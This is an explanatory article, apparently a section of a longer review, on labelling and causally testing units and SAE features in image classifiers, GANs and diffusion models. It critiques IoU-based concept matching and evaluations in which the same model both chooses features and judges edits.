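The cradle, the bus and the fire escape all have vertical rails, but the data set has no label for them. Software that judged units by how similar their names are would count this unit as a mixture. Combining names therefore can't make up for a missing label, and the unit for letterbox bars in a GAN would raise the same problem.

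The price of compositional labels is a very large search. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of possible labels with up to n names, when there are N names in total and c ways to connect them:

number of labels = Σ c^(k−1) × N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1), for k = 1 to n

Combining 1,105 names with three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT) gives about 12 billion labels of up to three names, and about 5 × 10³⁴ of up to ten. Each label must be compared with the unit's map at every pixel.

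Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. Their algorithm starts with the ten best single names, combines each with every other name, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This tests only about 300,000 labels to reach a length of ten names. But it can miss the best label, because two names that fit well together may each fit badly alone. "White" and "building" both cover many pixels outside a feature for white buildings, so both could be left out of the first ten.

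La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm made it possible to find the best label with certainty, in a time comparable to beam search. It counts pixels that have one name separately from those that have several. For pixels with one name, the counts alone determine the effect of adding another name with AND, OR or AND NOT. For the others, the counts give an upper and a lower limit on that effect. The algorithm discards a label, and everything it could build from that label, if even the most favourable outcome is worse than the best label found so far.

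When names overlapped, 10–40% of the labels from earlier beam searches were not the best ones. Overlaps are common in masks from a tagger and a detector, which can label the same pixels "building" and "white house". La Rosa and Gilpin note that the masks may come from an external model, so the method could also work for generated images. The method's guarantee covers only the IoU on a given set of masks, so the best label for faulty masks may still describe the feature badly.

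### Matching a concept and representing it

Some philosophers doubt that such labels show what a unit represents. Freiesleben rejects the view that networks store human concepts in single units, partly on the basis of the results in Network Dissection. Even the best examples have an IoU of about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units pass the cutoff of 0.04, and about a quarter of the names match any unit. Yet up to 37 units match "airplane".

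Freiesleben's complaint about the low IoU cutoff of 0.04 holds mainly for small objects. Each unit's active region covers 0.5% of all positions. If an object covers 10% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.5/10 = 0.05, and about 81% of the active region must lie on the object to reach the cutoff. If the object covers only 1% of the pixels, about 12% of the region is enough.

The names that match no unit are a greater problem for the view he disputes. If each concept had its own unit, we should be able to find most of those units with a good word list. The network may represent the missing concepts with combinations of units, or it may not need them. Either way, the matched units can't be taken as a full list of what the network can represent. The 37 airplane units are also hard to reconcile with one unit per concept, though they could correspond to different parts or views of an airplane.

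Freiesleben mainly objects that a match doesn't show whether the unit plays the concept's role. He cites a follow-up study in which removing a unit from a classifier reduced its accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in an extreme case. He infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. That doesn't follow, because if any one of the 37 were enough to recognise an airplane, accuracy would drop only once all of them were gone. Only removing all 37 together would show whether he is right.

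He also points to research on selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to some classes than to others. Training a network to be less selective sometimes improved its performance, while forcing it to be more selective reduced it. Units that match concepts may therefore be common in networks without being necessary for what the networks do.

Defenders of the method can reply that a match is still informative if it holds across very different appearances. It does for the dining-table unit in Bau and colleagues' GAN and for the "bullring" unit, which responds to fields for many sports. The rotation test in Network Dissection also makes chance an unlikely explanation for a match.

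This reply answers the claim that an IoU of 0.3 is too low to mean anything, but not the objection about the concept's role. Variety among the matched objects also doesn't rule out every other explanation. If tables in dining rooms are usually in the middle of the picture, a unit that is active in that position will match tables of every colour.

Mu and Andreas found indirect evidence on the question of use. Their image classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activated well-explained units, with a correlation of 0.31 between a unit's IoU and accuracy on those images. In a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the units with the clearest labels responded to crude cues that misled the model, such as the word "sleeping" in the second sentence. A unit can therefore match a human concept very well because the model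 has learned a bad shortcut.

Freiesleben is more hopeful about generators. He expects producing images to require a richer set of concepts than classifying them, and he calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it changes the units and observes the result.

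## Testing whether changing a feature changes the object

To test whether later layers use a unit to draw trees, researchers intervene by forcing the unit to a chosen value and checking whether the trees in the finished picture change. Overlap can't show this, however many images researchers score, because a unit can be active where trees appear without helping to draw them.

Switching a feature off tests whether it is necessary for generating an object, and switching it on tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two features can each produce a tree alone, switching off only one leaves the tree in place, but switching on either one adds a tree.

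Researchers still use masks in these experiments to help choose the features, to mark where to make the change, and in some studies to measure the result.

### The average causal effect

Bau and colleagues switch a set of units off by setting them to zero. To switch the units on, they need a suitable value for each one. For doors, this is the unit's average activation at the grid positions where the segmenter finds a door, with more weight on positions that the door covers more fully. They then compute the average causal effect of the set on the object:

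effect = share of object pixels with the units on − share of object pixels with the units off

They divide the result by the object's share of the pixels in ordinary images, so that rare and common objects are comparable.

Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels in a GAN's church scenes, but only 2% when the tree units are switched off. When the units are switched on at random positions, the segmenter labels 27% of those positions as tree. The effect is 0.27 − 0.02 = 0.25, or 2.5 after dividing by the normal coverage of 0.10. Units that are active where trees appear but don't cause them would have an effect near zero, however high their IoU.

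### Searching for a set of 20 units

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for sets of 20. A layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, far too many to test. They instead gave every unit u a dial α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention acts on it. If r is the unit's ordinary activation and k is its "on" value, then

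off: (1 − α_u) r
on: α_u k + (1 − α_u) r

With r = 4, k = 10 and α_u = 0.5, the unit goes to 2 in the "off" image and to 7 in the "on" image. Since the dials are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all 512 at once to minimise

loss = −effect + λ |α|

The second term penalises large dial settings, which keeps the set small. At the end, the 20 units with the highest dial settings form the set, and the other dials go to zero.

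Most positions in a church scene carry no information about doors, because no door could appear there. Bau and colleagues therefore chose positions for the search so that half already show the object and the other half would show it if all 512 units were set to their "on" values. For the final measurement, they used whole images when switching units off and uniformly sampled positions when switching them on.

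The search starts each unit's dial at the unit's IoU with the object divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so a unit with half the highest IoU starts at 0.5. Well-matched units therefore start higher, and the search can lower their dials if they have little effect. A unit that helps to draw trees without overlapping them starts near zero, and its dial may never rise high enough for the unit to enter the set.

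Bau and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing units by removing growing numbers of tree units from a church GAN, once in the order found by the search and once in order of IoU. As they removed more units in the searched order, more trees disappeared while the buildings stayed. They plotted the effects of both orders but did not discuss the difference. The search maximises the plotted quantity, so it would be surprising if its units did worse. The size of the difference is more useful, because it would show how far one can trust overlap when choosing units to edit, but it would need testing on many objects besides trees.

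### Objects that disappear and objects that stay

Bau and colleagues tested five objects in a GAN trained on conference rooms. For each object, they switched off a separate set of 20 units and measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared from 1,000 images. Most of the pixels for people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely.

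How easily an object can be removed depends on the scene as well as the object. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that removal is hard when the GAN has learned that the scene requires the object. Conference rooms need chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so nearly all the training photographs would show them.

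Another possibility is that more than 20 units can produce chairs, and the remaining ones still do so when 20 are switched off. Switching off larger and larger sets would help decide between the two explanations. If the chairs vanish after 60 units are switched off and the rest of the room stays intact, the GAN can generate a conference room without chairs, and the original set was too small. If the whole room degrades before the chairs vanish, the chairs are more closely tied to the scene.

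### Doors in buildings but not in the sky

Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 door units at a single grid position in the fourth layer of a church GAN. They used the same values every time, but the results depended on the surroundings. On a building, the intervention added a door whose size, orientation, material and style suited the wall. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window or brickwork. Near an existing door, the intervention could enlarge that door. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

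To find out where the change was lost, Bau and colleagues followed it through the later layers and divided each channel's change by its usual magnitude. This relative change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was clearly stronger near buildings than near trees and sky. The later layers evidently suppress a door that does not fit, though the researchers could not explain how.

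A single average hides this dependence. Suppose buildings cover a fifth of the positions. A set of units that always produces a door on buildings and never elsewhere has an average success rate of 20%, and so does a set that produces a door one time in five at any position, including in the sky. Bau and colleagues therefore also reported the effect separately for each kind of background, which requires the segmenter to also identify what was at the position before the change.

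### Moving an object to a chosen quadrant

In a diffusion model, the effect of a feature also depends on when someone changes it. Tinaz and colleagues tested this by trying to confine an object to one quadrant of the picture. They used the dictionary to find the features for the object, and edited the change Δ that the middle block makes to the activations:

inside the quadrant: Δ′ = Δ + β Σ f_c
outside it: Δ′ = Δ − Σ f_c

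The sum covers the directions f_c of all the object's features, and β sets the strength. They left the rest of Δ unchanged because passing it through the SAE would have lost part of it. The same strength did not suit all objects, so they also scaled β at each position by the length of the SAE coefficient vector there.

They made the change during the early (t from 1 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) or final (0.2 to 0) stage. The test covered all four quadrants and ten common objects, including dogs, books and cars. An edit succeeded if the centre of mass of CLIPSeg's scores for the object fell in the intended quadrant. In a second experiment, they used 1,000 prompts and added the direction of a single style feature, such as a cartoon look, across the whole picture.

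| Stage (SAE trained at) | Object in the intended quadrant | Style edits that succeeded | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (t = 1) | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle (t = 0.5) | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final (t = 0) | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, with 0 for identical images.

An edit that changes nothing scores 25% on the quadrant test, the same as chance, because the object stays in one quadrant and so matches exactly one of the four targets. The final stage is therefore indistinguishable from no effect, and the middle stage, at 35%, may be too. If each of the 40 combinations of object and quadrant contributed one image, 35% would be 14 successes, compared with the 10 expected by chance, and chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in ten.

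The features at t = 0.5 and t = 0 predict the finished layout with higher IoU than those at t = 1, but changing them hardly moves an object. This is probably because the noisy image passed from step to step already contains the layout by then. The late features follow that layout, and altering them leaves it in place. A high IoU late in generation is therefore poor evidence that a feature controls where the object goes.

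The features at t = 0.5 still affect the image. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left, a tea cup in that corner turned into a book, and the large book stayed where it was. The feature evidently still produced books locally. The quadrant test can count this as a failure because the large book dominates the centre of mass. Other edits at this stage distorted the picture without moving anything.

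The stages also differed in the strength β, which was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one, and each stage used a different SAE with its own features. The early edits needed to be strong, probably because information can bypass the edited block through the U-Net's skip connections and through the run with the empty prompt. Some of the decline from 80% to 35% could come from the tenfold lower strength. Testing the same range of strengths at every stage and reporting the best success rate for each would show whether it does, though stronger edits in the middle stage might only add to the distortions.

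The style edits worked best in the middle stage. In the early stage, they changed the composition without adding the style, and in the final stage they altered only minor textures. The success rates show this difference less clearly because any increase in CLIP similarity to the feature's dictionary words counted as a success, so an edit with random effects would succeed about half the time. The size of the increase separates the stages better, averaging 0.021 in the middle stage and 0.006 to 0.007 in the others. Switching on a style feature can also reveal its meaning, which measuring its overlap with object masks cannot do.

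### Exchanging features between two images

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that uses masks to choose features and the places to edit. It runs SDXL Turbo twice with the same starting noise and two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny". One run, the source, supplies features for the other, the target:

1. Generate both images and record the SAE features in four blocks.
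2. Use Grounded SAM 2 to outline the pig in one image and the bunny in the other.
3. Rank the features by how much more they contribute inside the source mask than inside the target mask.
4. Generate the target image again. Inside the masks, subtract some of the target's features and add some of the source's.

The ranking in step 3 uses each feature's share of the total activation:

rank of a feature = its share inside the source mask − its share inside the target mask

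If a snout feature makes up 4% of the activation on the pig and 0.5% on the bunny, it scores 0.035. A fur feature that is equally strong on both animals scores 0 and is not exchanged.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an older benchmark for image editing, and cover nine kinds of edit, from changing an object to changing the background or style. Surkov and colleagues started with 50 pairs of prompts for each kind. They tested only the pairs for which both images showed the relevant things and the masks selected only those things, which left 296 of the 450. The results therefore describe how well feature exchange works when the masks are good.

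CLIP similarity between the new image and the source's prompt measures whether the edit took place, and LPIPS measures how much the new image differs from the original target image. A good method raises CLIP similarity a lot while changing the image little. Surkov and colleagues compared the SAE features with two baselines. The first exchanges individual neurons. Each block has 51,200 of them, ten times the number of SAE features. The second is a form of steering that exchanges the whole change in activations inside the masks, without any selection.

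For the same visual change, SAE features gave a higher similarity than both baselines in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. The generator can draw the object elsewhere because the new image still uses the original prompt, which names the object, and the edit acts only inside the old outline. This would have counted as a success in a removal test limited to the area inside the mask.

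Steering with the full activations was also highly effective, and exchanging more features brought the SAE edits closer to it. So the main advantage of the features seems to be that exchanging only some of them gives a partial or more precise edit.

Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most came from the last of the four blocks, and for the other edits most came from the third. Few came from the first block, although switching on its features by hand strongly affected the composition. Prompts that differ in one word produce pictures with similar compositions, so the ranking is unlikely to select composition features. The number of features selected from a block therefore depends on the task as well as the block's influence.

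### Ranking features inside the object's mask

Baker used the same difference of shares to find features for 20 objects from UnlearnCanvas. One share comes from images of the object and the other from images of the remaining 19, and both count only positions inside SAM 3 masks. Baker's ESSI builds on SAeUron, which averages over the whole image, so SAeUron's ranking could include a feature for the jungle behind the bears.

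To remove an object, Baker multiplied the activation of the selected features by zero, which switches them off, or by a negative number, which pushes them in the opposite direction. To insert an object, Baker added the features' directions inside the SAM 3 mask of a different subject, for example to put a sandwich where a bear was.

The removal score averages two rates. The first is the share of 50 images of the target object that a classifier no longer recognises as that object. The second is the share of 950 images of other objects that the classifier still recognises. Leaving every image unchanged scores about 0.5, and so does destroying every image. The insertion score is the average change in the classifier's output for the new object divided by the average change in its outputs for the other 19 objects.

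| Test | ESSI | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, strength found by search | 0.911 | 0.960 |
| Removal, strength set by a probe | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| Insertion, searched removal strength with the sign reversed | 2.641 | 2.476 |
| Insertion, probe's removal strength with the sign reversed | 1.570 | 1.395 |
| Insertion, strength set by a separate probe | 1.994 | 2.592 |

With strengths chosen by search, SAeUron removed the object from 93.7% of its images and ESSI from 82.7%, while ESSI did slightly less damage to the other objects (99.5% recognised, against 98.3%). ESSI scored much lower than SAeUron on three objects: humans (0.510 against 0.869), flowers (0.559 against 0.965) and architecture (0.640 against 0.865). Averaged over the other 17 objects, the two methods' scores are practically equal.

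The result for humans shows how locating an object differs from controlling it. ESSI decides how many features to keep by how well a classifier can locate the object with them. Switching off the features it chose for humans hardly changed the pictures, so the generator could still draw people without them. Adding the same features elsewhere gave an insertion score of 2.601, more than twice SAeUron's 1.177. The features may be sufficient for drawing something human without being necessary. Some doubt remains about whether they are sufficient because the insertion score ignores the direction of the change, so an edit that made the picture look less human would also raise it.

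The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, because SAeUron and ESSI also differ in how they choose and apply their edits. SAeUron tests combinations of feature count and strength and keeps the one that works best on generated images. ESSI sets the count with a classifier and searches only for the strength. SAeUron also edits only positions where a feature is unusually active, whereas ESSI edits every position where it is active at all. Running SAeUron's full search on a ranking restricted to the masks would show what the masks contribute.

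All of these results also come from one random seed. The insertion scores use 19 images per object, and ESSI's range from 0.613 for jellyfish to 5.348 for dogs. With searched strengths, ESSI was ahead on ten objects, behind on seven and tied on three. Another seed could easily reverse the order of two scores as close as 2.641 and 2.476.

ESSI's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation than SAeUron. It uses about an eighth of SAeUron's operations when the search for a strength is included, which the scores of 0.911 and 2.641 both require. Choosing the features alone takes about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron's joint search.

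### Changes inside and outside a fixed region

*D-Scope* uses a mask to separate the intended effect of an edit from its side effects. Its benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 targets, such as "red dress" or "wooden table", in ten contexts each. SAM 3 outlines the object in the unedited image, and this mask then stays fixed. The method adds one SAE direction at every position inside the mask and at every denoising step:

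h′ = h + ρ R u

Here h is the activation vector at a position, u is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, R is the typical length of activation vectors at that step, and ρ sets the strength of the edit. Both pictures use the same prompt and starting noise, so any difference between them comes from the edit.

The gain inside the mask is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the region and the target phrase. The change outside the mask is an LPIPS distance. The study compares the single feature with two references that use more information. One adds the full difference in activations between a run with the original prompt and one with a new prompt describing the target. The other generates an image from the new prompt. The table gives the gain inside, followed by the change outside, both multiplied by 1,000. For the single feature, it shows the result from the best of 15 SAEs.

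| Edit | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 33.4 / 166 | 22.6 / about 55 | 30.0 / 242 |
| Full difference in activations | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
| New prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |

Changing one feature achieves 78% to 86% of the gain from the full difference. On the two SANA models, it also changes more outside the mask than the full difference does, while gaining less inside it. The edit is applied only inside the mask, but its effect spreads because attention lets positions outside the mask draw on the altered positions inside.

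Subtracting a reference phrase during retrieval raised the average gain by 40% on SANA-Sprint and 44% on SANA, but by only 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. It also had side effects outside the mask, where the change grew for all 15 SAEs on SANA but shrank for 14 of them on Nitro-1-PixArt. A plausible explanation, given in *D-Scope*, is that retrieval uses the patches that activate a feature, while the side effects depend on what the feature's direction does when added to the network. Likewise, overlap with a mask measures only where a feature is active, so it doesn't show whether changing the feature controls the object.

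These are best-case gains, because the method tried several strengths for every case and kept the one with the highest gain. If noise raises some scores and lowers others, taking the maximum favours the high ones, so even a useless direction could show a small gain. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the mask.

### When one model chooses and judges

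After intervening on a generator, researchers usually use another model to check whether the object has changed. The result is most likely to be misleading when they also used that model to help choose the features.

| Study | Chooses the features | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | segmenter | the same segmenter |
| Tinaz and colleagues | tagger, detector and SAM | CLIPSeg |
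| Surkov and colleagues | Grounded SAM 2 | CLIP and LPIPS |
| Baker | SAM 3 and a probe | object classifier |
| *D-Scope* | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 and LPIPS |

Bau and colleagues use the segmenter to obtain the initial IoU scores, the "on" values, the quantity that the search maximises and the final result. The search rewards any set of units that makes the segmenter stop labelling pixels as trees, whether the trees are removed or only distorted until the segmenter labels them as something else. Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels before the edit. Afterwards the segmenter finds them on 2%, but a person would still outline them on 6%. The measured removal would be 80%, twice the true removal of 40%.

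Segmenters misread distorted images, as when they labeled parts of distorted bedrooms "sky". Even a clean edit can be ambiguous. In some scenes, switching off the window units replaced the windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings. The window pixel count then indicates complete removal, although the GAN still draws a framed rectangle on the wall.

Distortion makes removal look more successful, since an unrecognisable dog no longer counts as a dog, but it usually makes insertion look less successful, because a distorted shape rarely looks like a dog. Baker points out that replacing an image with noise would give a perfect removal rate, which is why the score includes images of other objects. This guards against edits that damage every image, but an edit that ruins only the pictures of dogs would still get a perfect score. Evidence from insertion is therefore harder to produce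 by accident, provided that the score requires the new object to be recognisable.

The quadrant test has a weakness of this kind, even though CLIPSeg, which scores the edits, was not used to choose the features. CLIPSeg gives every pixel a score, so there is always a centre of mass, even when the picture contains no dog. A strong edit could count as a success just by filling the quadrant with texture that scores slightly higher for "dog" than the rest of the picture. The examples that Tinaz and colleagues show contain recognisable objects in the intended places, so this probably doesn't explain most of the 80%. Requiring a minimum score, or having people look at a sample, would rule it out.

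*D-Scope* uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature, select the strength of the edit and measure the gain. One result gives some reason for caution about using the same model for all three. On SANA-Sprint, adding the full difference in activations scored higher (38.8) than generating an image from the target prompt (37.9), even though that prompt describes exactly the desired result. This may be partly because a new prompt can move the object out of the fixed mask. But the strength of the activation edit was also chosen to raise the SigLIP 2 score, while the prompt was not tuned this way.

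A better design uses one model to choose the units and another, preferably trained on different data, to judge the effect. Bau and colleagues came close to this when they switched off 20 units they had picked by hand for causing visible flaws. They didn't use a segmenter to choose the units or score the results. The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, meaning the images became more like real ones, and raters preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units left the FID at 43.17 and the preference at 49.9%, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

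The same control would work for objects. Researchers could add random directions of the same length at the same positions and count how often the judge no longer detects the object. If random edits "remove" the dog in 30% of images and edits to the dog features do so in 80%, the 30% is the rate expected from disturbance alone. For a GAN, the random units should also be about as active as the chosen ones, since setting a unit to zero has no effect where it is already inactive.
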